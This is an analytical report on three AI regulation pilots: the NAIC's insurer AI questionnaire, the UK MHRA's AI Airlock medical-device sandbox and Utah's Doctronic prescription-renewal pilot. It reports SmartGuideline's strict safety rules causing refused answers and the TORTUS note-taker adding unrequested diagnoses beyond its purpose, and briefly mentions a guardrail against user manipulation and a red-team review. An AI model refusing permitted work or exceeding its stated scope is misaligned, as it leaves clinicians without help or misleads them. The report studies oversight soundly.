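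This works for financial examinations but could hide harm to customers. Suppose an insurer sets its threshold at $20 million, and a claims model wrongly denies 5,000 claims averaging $800 each. The customers lose $4 million, which hardly affects the insurer's finances. Although the tool counts models with direct consumer impact separately from those with material financial impact, Exhibit A has only one space for the threshold. A regulator who accepts a financial figure there might never learn about the claims model.

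The definition of inherent risk has the same slant: it covers economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting before controls are applied, but doesn't mention harm to customers. In the same revision, the NAIC removed an earlier definition of the "degree of potential harm to consumers".

Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told the working group in June that some questions meant for financial examinations seemed to companies to be more about consumer protection, which raised the question of whether one tool could serve both purposes. A simple remedy would be to set two thresholds, one in dollars for the insurer's finances and one in the number of customers affected.

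### What consumers' representatives raised

Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative at NAIC meetings, described a "nobody home" problem, in which several departments and suppliers each run part of a process and a customer who receives a wrong decision cannot find anyone who understands enough of the process to correct it. Wilson-Bilik replied that a Colorado law requires companies to designate a trained person with authority to override important automated decisions.

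The September version covers part of this by requiring insurers to explain whether a person reviews decisions that affect consumers, how they resolve errors and how they track complaints about AI. It has no question about whether a customer can reach someone with the power to change a decision.

A larger weakness for consumers is that the tool relies on insurers to report on themselves. No part of it requires the examiner to run a model or compare decisions across groups of customers. In Exhibit C, an insurer describes how it tests for unfair discrimination and gives the date of its last test, but the form has no space for the result. Regulators can reasonably answer that the tool only supplements their ordinary examinations, in which they can demand records and check them. Those checks protect customers only if examiners carry them out, and the public updates on the pilot do not report how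 often they did.

### Revisions and the vote

In the summer the NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to reduce confusion about its purpose. Version 5.0 followed in September, and the staff summary, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, attributes several changes to the pilot. The main ones were:

- clearer instructions on whether a question concerns an AI model or the wider system around it
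- an explicit request for an inventory of models, which the previous version had only implied
- new checklist questions on materiality and on how the insurer oversees other companies' models
- a request for document names and page numbers, so that examiners can find the evidence behind an answer

The page numbers are a small but useful change because an examiner can use them to check the answer against the document. Most of the other revisions clarify wording. A pilot like this is likely to reveal unclear wording, since confused companies usually complain, but it is less likely to reveal questions that every insurer answers easily and from which the regulator learns nothing.

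The NAIC also added a definition of agentic AI, systems that carry out several steps without a person's input at each one, and began counting these systems together with generative AI. In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the working group what evidence he would want about such systems, including whether the insurer tests their permissions, logs their actions and can return the process to a safe state (NAIC, 2026). The new version of the tool has one broad question about autonomy and reversibility but none specifically about whether anyone has tested a shutdown.

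The timetable was tight. The NAIC planned to draft version 5.0 from feedback received by 1 August, but the survey of participating companies stayed open until 30 September. It would use the later responses to draft version 6.0, which would have only 14 days of public comment. The NAIC acknowledged that some states might not finish their pilots by the end of September.

The working group planned to consider version 7.0 at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting, with the goal of adopting it. NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) lists the group's session for 16 November. The exhibits are optional, so each state would decide whether to use them even after adoption. The NAIC said it would also use lessons from the pilot in later versions, which makes the early date easier to defend.

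### Answers on paper and tests of the model

Suppose two insurers use the same claims model and give identical answers in Exhibits B and C. Both have a policy, a committee and a person who reviews each refusal. Reviewers at the first insurer have ten minutes per claim and overturn one refusal in twelve, while those at the second have 30 seconds and overturn none. The second may be refusing thousands of valid claims despite giving the same answers. Imsirovic told the regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

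He also said that insurers' most consistent answer to his questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. If nearly every company gives that answer, it cannot help an examiner decide which ones to investigate. Asking how many of the model's recommendations staff overturned last year would distinguish companies better, although a low number could mean either that staff rarely challenge the model or that the model is good. To find out which, the examiner would have to reopen a sample of claims or run the model on cases with known answers.

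Some insurers may give wrong answers without being dishonest. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, warned the working group that companies may not be able to identify all their AI models. States could measure this at a few insurers by comparing the inventory with software contracts and supplier payments and counting the systems missing from the inventory. They could also use the same insurers' complaint records and claims files to check whether the models the insurers had rated as low risk caused less harm. The published plans for the pilot include neither check.

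A technical test has the opposite limitation, because someone must first choose a system to test. If an insurer has never told the regulator about its roof model, nobody will test it. Testing the model also can't show who approved it, whether the board knows about it, or what the insurer would do if the supplier suddenly changed it.

Questionnaires can also show regulators which risks insurers share. Imsirovic warned that many insurers may depend on the same suppliers, models or data, so one fault could affect all of them, while each company sees only its own dependence. If 40 insurers name the same supplier of roof images in Exhibit D, regulators could test that supplier's model once instead of leaving each company to find the same fault. To notice the shared supplier, regulators would need to combine answers across states, which the confidentiality rules may make difficult.

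## The UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) began in April 2024. Whereas the NAIC's questionnaire tested how well insurers could describe their AI, the Airlock brings companies and regulators together to find out, using real products, where the rules for medical devices don't fit AI.

Those rules date from 2002 and depend heavily on a product's intended purpose, which its manufacturer defines. A product with a medical purpose is a medical device, and the purpose also determines its risk class and how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Manufacturers can generally register devices in the lowest class, Class I, without an outside check. An independent organisation called an Approved Body assesses riskier devices before sale. This system suits devices that behave the same way every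 time, but a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

Joining the Airlock did not give a product approval. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), staff did not assess whether the pilot products complied with the law, review the companies' technical files or see their test data.

The Airlock's terms also make the testing sound closer to live use than it was. A "simulation" was a workshop in which experts discussed a product. "Virtual" testing was done on a computer. "Real-world" testing kept the product's outputs out of decisions about patients, and in Phase 2 the MHRA defined it as using past or synthetic data. No product influenced anyone's care, so the evidence comes, at best, from shadow running.

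### Four products from forty applications

The MHRA received about 40 applications in two weeks in autumn 2024, roughly three-quarters of them from companies with fewer than 50 employees. Two reviewers assessed each application. Applicants needed a product that was ready to test. For anything beyond a workshop, they also needed their own data and testing environment. The MHRA interviewed nine applicants and chose five in November. One then became insolvent, which left four to finish testing by the following March.

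Applicants most often wanted to know whether their product counted as a medical device. Three of the four remaining companies had hoped to explore this question, but the MHRA left it out of the pilot because time was short and other regulators were already examining it.

| Product | Regulatory question | Test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips) drafts the summary of a radiology report | Can synthetic reports serve as test data, and can an AI model mark the results? | One language model wrote 4,000 synthetic reports; another scored summaries | Two radiologists agreed with 65 to 84 per cent of the AI judge's scores, depending on the quality measured |
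| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) answers doctors' questions from official guidelines | Can good design control invented answers? | People checked 436 answers each from SmartGuideline and ChatGPT-4o | No invented answers from SmartGuideline, 23 from ChatGPT-4o |
| OncoFlow prepares cancer cases for team meetings | Is a more accurate model harder to explain? | Developers compared models on hospital reports and surveyed 16 clinicians | Language models extracted data with up to 90 per cent accuracy; simpler software did much worse |
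| FAMOS (Newton's Tree) monitors other companies' AI | Can monitoring reveal risks before they cause harm? | Staff at two NHS sites reviewed 180 chest X-ray reports | Agreement with the AI rose over time at one site |

### Finding errors in generated text

SmartGuideline searches official guidance for relevant passages and writes its answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation). To test it, AutoMedica assigned doctors questions drawn from national guidance without telling them which system was answering. Evaluators then counted hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported content, and omissions, meaning failures to answer when the system had the information.

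An early version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, compared with six in 80 from ChatGPT-4o. But it failed to answer 35 questions (8.5 per cent), while ChatGPT-4o answered all of its questions. Strict safety rules had made SmartGuideline unable to handle small changes in wording. In the next version, AutoMedica reduced the omissions to five in 436, again with no hallucinations. The tool still had problems with some wording. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed a referral, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

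This is a good result, but with only 436 answers the true hallucination rate could be as high as 0.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The questions also came from the same guidance that SmartGuideline searches, so the test provided little evidence of how the tool responds when the guidance has no answer. AutoMedica did not have time to compare the tool with a doctor looking up the guideline, which would be a more useful comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

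The company combined the likelihood and severity of errors into a risk score of 2 for SmartGuideline and 9 for ChatGPT-4o. It gave omissions the lowest severity, reasoning that a doctor cannot act on a missing answer. That rating is too low, because a doctor who gets no answer about a drug's side effects may prescribe it from memory.

AutoMedica also put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each. The answers averaged 97 per cent on one measure of similarity in meaning. Such scores help to spot large changes, but they can miss a changed dose, because "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" are very similar sentences. For a medical product, a regulator should also ask how often the dose, drug or recommendation changed between answers.

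The Philips test examined whether an AI judge could take over some of the checking. The judge scored summaries for accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the report supported each statement). The two radiologists agreed with it most often on clarity and least often on completeness. The judge sometimes marked a summary down for groundedness when the actual fault was an omission. It also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended a next step, even an inappropriate one such as surgery, which radiologists would not normally suggest.

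The human grades were also an unreliable standard. In a separate exercise, the two radiologists compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals, and their grades showed no significant positive correlation. The sample was small and the radiologists may have needed more training, but a judge cannot agree closely with two experts who disagree with each other.

In a better test of the judge, Philips planted 100 errors in real reports and another 100 in synthetic ones, for example by swapping left and right. The MHRA did not publish how many the judge caught, which would have been the most useful figure in the case study. It also acknowledged that the language model had already been trained on the hospital records underlying the test.

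### Explaining an answer and noticing over-reliance

OncoFlow extracts facts from patients' records and matches them to treatment guidelines. Its developers estimated how much each fact, such as tumour size, influenced the output. They also had the model set out its reasoning, which helped them trace errors.

Of the 16 clinicians surveyed, 12 called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and all wanted explanations that combined text and pictures. The survey recorded their preferences but did not test whether explanations improve their decisions. OncoFlow could have tested this by giving clinicians some wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how many they rejected. A persuasive explanation might make a wrong answer harder to spot. The MHRA lists over-reliance caused by explanations among the problems that current standards do not fully address.

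Newton's Tree studied over-reliance directly. Its FAMOS dashboard tracks the quality of an AI system's input images, the pattern of its results, and how often staff agree with it. A change in image quality or results can be a sign of drift, a decline in performance caused by changes in patients, scanners or other conditions. Very high agreement can be a sign of automation bias, where people accept the AI's answer without checking it properly.

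The readers' agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were four trainees who worked irregular hours, including nights. Leeds had three radiographers, each with more than ten years' experience, and one trainee, all working normal hours. Tiredness or inexperience may have made the Glasgow readers too trusting. Trainees might also agree more often because they are learning from an AI that is usually right. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by checking whether the readers also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. However, with only four readers at each site, one person could have caused the difference, and the analysis was still unfinished when the MHRA published it.

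The pilot did not settle how much agreement is too much, or who should act when a dashboard shows an alert. Manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage enough.

### Seven products in Phase 2

The MHRA received 51 applications for Phase 2, which officially ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and chose seven products. These covered three themes, including the question about intended purpose that the MHRA had left out of the pilot. Three products went through technical testing, and the other four appeared only in workshops, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

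| Theme | Product | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and validation | TORTUS | Writes notes from consultations | Tested |
| | Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Advise and monitor people losing weight | Workshop |
| Performance evaluation | PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Tested |
| | Octopath | Reviews tissue slides for cancer | Workshop |
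| Planned changes and monitoring | Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital stays for discharge | Tested |
| | Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | Workshop |
| | DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | Workshop |

### A note-taker that starts to diagnose

TORTUS, made by Tortus AI, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a patient mentions tiredness and heavy periods, and the note adds "likely iron deficiency anaemia", which nobody said. The tool has moved from recording the consultation towards diagnosing the patient, although Tortus AI has not changed the tool's stated purpose.

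The company tested two safeguards, first offline and then by shadow running. The Shell finds and removes hallucinated content, and the Context Guardrail is meant to stop users from manipulating the model into doing other tasks. Both worked offline. In the shadow run the Shell still worked, but the guardrail had no significant effect because ordinary users rarely tried to manipulate the system. The offline test had correctly measured how well the guardrail resisted such attempts.

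Without active safeguards, about 39 per cent of notes showed signs of content outside the manufacturer's stated purpose for the tool. With safeguards, 20 per cent still did. The Shell may explain most of the fall, since the guardrail had little effect, but the MHRA does not give the number of notes or separate figures for the two safeguards.

TORTUS also had a precision of 0.989 in the shadow run. If that means 98.9 per cent of the statements in its notes were correct, and errors occur independently, a note with 30 statements would have about a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Clinicians at the workshop pointed out that their own notes are not reliably 99 per cent accurate, so perfection is the wrong standard. They and the other experts favoured a measure that combined the frequency and severity of errors.

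The experts also expected users to check less carefully as they came to trust an accurate tool. The MHRA suggests monitoring how long clinicians spend reviewing notes and how much they edit. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Every few months, a manufacturer could test vigilance more directly by giving clinicians old notes with planted errors and counting how many they find.

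When Numan's workshop considered intended purpose, general diet advice seemed to participants like ordinary wellness support. Once the software remembered a user's symptoms, explained their blood results and worked within a clinical service, they saw it as a medical device, even though each feature seemed low-risk on its own. Their answers also depended on how the MHRA asked. They put considerable weight on disclaimers and wording when discussing intended purpose in general terms, but cared much more about what the product did when they saw a concrete example. An assessor who reads only the manufacturer's description could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who uses the product.

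### When the experts may be wrong

Developers of diagnostic software usually measure it against human experts. Octopath's developers said it found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists, and that chemical staining supported a high proportion of its findings. If pathologists mark 100 cells and the software marks those plus 32 others, a test that treats the pathologists' marks as correct counts the extra 32 as mistakes, even though some may be dividing cells the pathologists missed.

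Panakeia argued that when no gold standard exists, a manufacturer should report how often its product agrees with the existing test and not call the result accuracy. It also proposed measuring how often PANProfiler gives a definite result and could therefore replace a laboratory test. A hospital could use this figure to estimate savings, but it would also need the error rate, because a manufacturer could raise the figure by having its product give definite results in more doubtful cases.

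Results also vary with how a laboratory stains and scans its slides. Panakeia proposed a national reference dataset with difficult cases and samples from different sites and populations. Workshop participants supported the idea but asked who would own and maintain it. If developers also trained their products on the dataset, good scores on it would be weak evidence that the products work.

### Updating a device without starting again

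Under current UK law, a significant change to a device can require another assessment, but it is difficult to decide which changes are significant. Panakeia compared two versions of PANProfiler and found that the second performed better and kept the same purpose and risk class. Existing rules could in principle handle the update, but it was unclear under them whether it needed a new assessment.

One solution is a predetermined change control plan, like those the FDA can approve in the US, which lists future changes and the tests each one must pass. NHS England drafted one for Safe Summarisation, and it would work roughly like this:

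1. NHS England decides to replace the language model that writes the summaries.
2. The plan sets out what evidence it needs and who must approve the change.
3. Staff test the new version for hallucinations and missing information.
4. If the results miss the agreed thresholds, the change does not go ahead.
5. After release, staff monitor the same measures and can return to the old version.

It makes sense to use the same measures before and after an update, because monitoring then shows whether the thresholds were adequate. Developers must still decide what counts as the same kind of change. Replacing a model with another from the same family may be a minor change, while switching to one that reasons differently may require much more testing. NHS England also found that an AI judge was not enough as the only check on summaries.

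A change outside the model can matter more than a change to it. DeepX asked whether a plan could gradually reduce the number of AI results that clinicians confirm, which would make the software more autonomous without changing it. Utah's AI prescribing pilots address this directly. DeepX also wanted to correct the software's weaker performance on under-represented skin tones, but limited UK data make it hard to show that an improvement for one group has not harmed another.

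Eye2Gene showed why thresholds are hard to set for rare diseases. Among 20 patients, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent means two more errors, which could easily be chance. A widely used summariser has the opposite problem, because even a trivial change becomes statistically significant with enough summaries. The MHRA therefore wants manufacturers to justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

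### What participants criticised

A University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae evaluated the pilot and interviewed 25 people. Participants valued direct access to regulators and experts. Several companies felt the short schedule limited what they could explore, and some spent longer than expected writing test plans. One stakeholder said the workshops included many people who did not contribute.

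The testing was also incomplete. Philips had no time to check AutoImpression's clinical accuracy, and AutoMedica postponed a further comparison with ChatGPT-4o's underlying model because of the cost. Requiring companies to bring their own data helped the MHRA start quickly but favoured better-prepared applicants.

Phase 2 grouped its products by theme after some stakeholders had asked for a clearer focus. The MHRA held the workshops in person, which pilot participants had preferred. It also planned "slightly extended schedules", according to its *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025).

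The extra time was not enough. The research agency Woodnewton, which evaluated Phase 2, heard complaints about a six-month schedule with several strands of work at once. Technical experts thought testing alone should take six to 12 months. The three companies that ran tests finished their analysis in April and May 2026, after the phase officially ended. Participants also reported too much administration and unclear terminology, and wanted more AI specialists in the team. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or thought people who knew the regulations well dominated them.

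Overall satisfaction was high in both evaluations, but the evaluations relied largely on the views of people involved in the programme. They are therefore better evidence about how the MHRA ran the programme than about whether it found the most important gaps in the law. Neither programme report gives the total cost or the hours companies spent, which other regulators would need to know before copying the scheme. Woodnewton's most consistent finding was that participants wanted the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clearer guidance and policy.

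### What became of the recommendations

The pilot led to 40 recommendations and Phase 2 to another 31. Most of the MHRA's own tasks involve writing guidance.

| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Create legal rules for planned changes | In draft regulations |
| Set out good practice for synthetic data | A separate report addressed it in 2025; guidance for text data remained a gap |
| Clarify when software is a medical device | New guidance covers note-taking tools; wider reform is still a proposal |
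| Support continuous monitoring, with thresholds and follow-up | The National Commission has backed monitoring |
| Give guidance on hallucinations and explanations | The MHRA said in 2025 that the findings would inform guidance in development |

The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, according to NSF's *MHRA Reform 2026* (2026). Under the draft, an Approved Body would approve a manufacturer's plan, and the manufacturer could then make the changes listed in it without full recertification. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* gives December 2026 as the expected adoption date and June 2027 as the date the rules would take effect, if Parliament agrees.

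It is hard to say how much of this is due to the Airlock. The FDA already had a similar power, and the MHRA had helped develop international principles for such plans. The draft also appeared a month before the Phase 2 report, which still recommends statutory rules. The new route would exclude Class I devices and general diagnostic tests, including PANProfiler, so Panakeia would still need clearer guidance on which updates are significant.

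The guidance on note-taking tools settles part of the question that TORTUS raised. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA does not regulate a tool as a medical device if it is intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. This gives companies a clear answer, but it relies on the tool's intended purpose, and the TORTUS test showed that a note-taking tool can go beyond that purpose without its maker intending it.

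The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework, and shared the Airlock's findings with the Commission. A year later, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people, the Commission published a report recommending continuous monitoring, advance approval of some changes and more use of sandboxes. It also warned that some products manufacturers can now register as Class I themselves may need an outside check, a weakness the Airlock's experts had also raised.

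The commission's most ambitious proposal is a staged licence for new AI models, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a model under close supervision, and its maker would have to show that it was safe before receiving fuller authorisation. The Airlock offers little evidence on how well this would work, because none of the products it tested affected patients' care and the MHRA never had to decide whether a product should move up a stage or stop.

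The government has promised a formal response to the Commission. Some of the proposals may need new powers. In September 2026 the government tabled amendments to its Health Bill that would support the development of a licensing regime for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

The Department of Health and Social Care is funding a third phase of the Airlock for three years from April 2026. The MHRA plans to link the phase's results to specific policy work and let the Commission's recommendations shape its priorities. Three years should allow the longer tests that participants wanted. The MHRA would also have time to follow a product after release and check whether its Airlock results predicted the errors clinicians later found.

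## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Since the winter of 2025–26, an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic has been recommending whether to renew real patients' prescriptions in Utah, whereas the UK's Airlock kept AI output away from decisions about patients. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a doctor checks each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, the state can let the system send renewals without waiting for a doctor.

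### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to study AI, recommend laws and arrange trials of products that existing rules would block. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The office and the agency can adjust how a rule applies to one company for a limited time, but only the legislature or a formal rulemaking can change the rule itself. National Law Review mentions two earlier agreements, one with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one with Dentacor to help diagnose dental conditions.

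The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Although titled a draft, it carries signatures from October 2025, and it runs for 12 months. The licensing division promises not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice and relaxes some telehealth rules. For example, if the AI follows the agreed steps, the division accepts that it has taken a proper medical history.

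Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the division has also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. This matters most in the later phases, when the AI can act before a doctor reviews the renewal. The AI office says in its FAQ that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians "are untouched". That may be true, but the division has agreed not to enforce them in the cases where a doctor relies most on the AI.

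The agreement leaves patients free to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the company also took out malpractice insurance for the system. But in its public terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, months after patients had begun using the service, the AI office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, though a lawyer could have found both clauses before launch.

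Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so Utah can stop a product without showing that it is dangerous. The ordinary rules then apply again. Utah has not yet ended its agreement with Doctronic, so nobody knows how easily patients who rely on the service would find another way to get their medicine.

Federal law still applies, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

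### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a man has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for three years and has no refills left. Under the agreement, he would go through these steps:

1. He opens an account and proves his identity through an outside service.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label, and the AI reads his name, the drug and the dose.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
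4. The AI asks about his condition, side effects, allergies, recent tests and other medicines.
5. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

Before discussing the prescription, Doctronic must tell patients who it is, that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge this, and the company's safety plan says they will consent to taking part.

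Doctronic reports to the AI office every month on how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It also sends complaints and a random sample of conversations with personal details removed.

The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. The company's own scientists wrote the study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in July that nobody had independently reviewed it. The study also tested how the AI handled new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription.

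### Three phases and a new gate

Schedule B of the agreement, which contains the safety plan, reduces the doctors' role in three steps.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The schedule lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including the AI's approval rate, how often doctors agree with the AI and, later, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. But it sets no pass marks, so the AI office could decide how much agreement was enough after seeing the results. That is a poor way to run a test when the company and the state both want the pilot to succeed.

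The state later changed the first gate. According to the FAQ, the whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs can advance separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, though the AI office must still approve the move. The change seems to have come early, because in January Fortune (2026) already described a gate of 250 renewals per medication category.

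This is an improvement. If 240 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood pressure and cholesterol, and three for blood thinners, the AI could have started sending blood-thinner renewals straight to pharmacies under the old gate after only three cases. Schedule C, the original drug list, has nine classes. If the state uses those as its groups, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 renewals before every group has advanced.

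The groups are still broad. The group for inflammation and pain includes cough medicine, asthma inhalers, ibuprofen and prednisone, which carry very different risks. It could pass with 200 inhaler renewals and hardly any prednisone renewals.

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and no patient comes to serious harm. If each renewal has the same probability of harm, *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

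(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. This gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 per cent, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24 per cent, or 1 in 417 |
| 2,250 | 0.13 per cent, or 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 |

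Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. With 20,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 240 people seriously harmed. The true rate is probably far lower, but 250 clean cases are too few to show that. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no serious harm, or about 47,000 if one patient is harmed.

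Even these figures overstate how well the AI performs in phase 1, because a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient, just as a safety driver prevents some crashes. To measure the AI's own performance, the state would have to count the dangerous renewals that doctors stopped.

The calculation also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who goes into hospital two months after a renewal may never tell the company. The AI office could ask for follow-up calls or, with patients' consent, check their names against hospital records.

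Phase 3 would be good at finding common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous. A random 5 per cent sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10 per cent sample about a 65 per cent chance, but the reviewing doctor would still have to recognise the danger.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase 1. The table applies the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

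| What the AI did | What doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second would have renewed | 43 |
| | Both doctors wanted more information | 22 |
| Passed to a doctor (280) | Doctor agreed that this was right | 193 |
| | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 per cent. Doctors agreed with only 69 per cent of the AI's decisions to pass a case on.

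Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91 per cent agreement rate came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84 to 95 per cent. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 89 to 93 per cent. Any regulator that publishes an agreement rate should also publish the number of cases.

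The mistakes seem to have been fairly mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated each disagreement between the AI and its doctors on a published scale of medical risk, and none rated above "minor-to-moderate". An outside red-team report found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users.

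The AI erred mainly towards caution, which the office welcomed. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the state should require a new set of checked cases, especially the kinds that the old version passed to doctors but the new one approves.

The company has a reason to make the AI escalate fewer cases. The FAQ says that Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but Schedule B makes the AI's approval rate one of the benchmarks. The company also sells quick renewals, so it benefits when fewer cases wait for a doctor.

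### Why agreement is a weak measure

The 97 per cent figure comes from a procedure in which a second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had not approved the AI's renewal. The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, so it could only raise the figure.

If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had wanted more information in 33 of them (5 per cent), the second doctor would have agreed with the AI in 665 of 720 cases (92 per cent), and both doctors would have agreed with it in only 86 per cent. Each of these is a reasonable measure of agreement, and the state reported one of the most favourable.

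Utah officials told the Medical Licensing Board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That would be impressive, since two careful doctors often differ. But to measure how often doctors agree, two of them have to review the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers, and second reviews of only the disputed cases are not enough.

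An agreement rate also needs a baseline for comparison. Across both groups of decisions, doctors agreed with the AI on about 85 per cent of requests. If they would have renewed the prescriptions in the 87 cases where they thought the AI was too cautious, a program that approved every request without asking any questions would have scored about 74 per cent. The AI did better than that, but only by about 11 percentage points.

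Another weakness is that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. Their employer wants the pilot to advance, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI doesn't ask a man on apixaban about unusual bruising, the doctor reading the conversation may not know about the bruising either and so agree with the AI. A better check would have an outside doctor interview a random sample of patients from scratch, before seeing what the AI recommended.

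Agreement between doctors and the AI also doesn't directly measure what happened to patients. Both can renew a blood pressure drug that is making someone faint, or refuse a renewal to a patient who then goes without treatment and has a stroke. The case for the pilot rests on preventing harm from missed medicine. The AI office's May 2026 memo cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. To find out whether Doctronic helps, the state would have to compare its users' blood pressure, hospital visits and days without medicine with those of similar patients who renew in the usual way. The office said on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

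### The Medical Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They said they had learned about the agreement only after the system was live, although Schedule B included a promise to share benchmark results with the state medical board. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose and ask whether the drug still works. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without that check can spend years on the wrong treatment.

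The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They offered to let the Board review the data and future proposals, but said that letters like the Board's should come out of public meetings.

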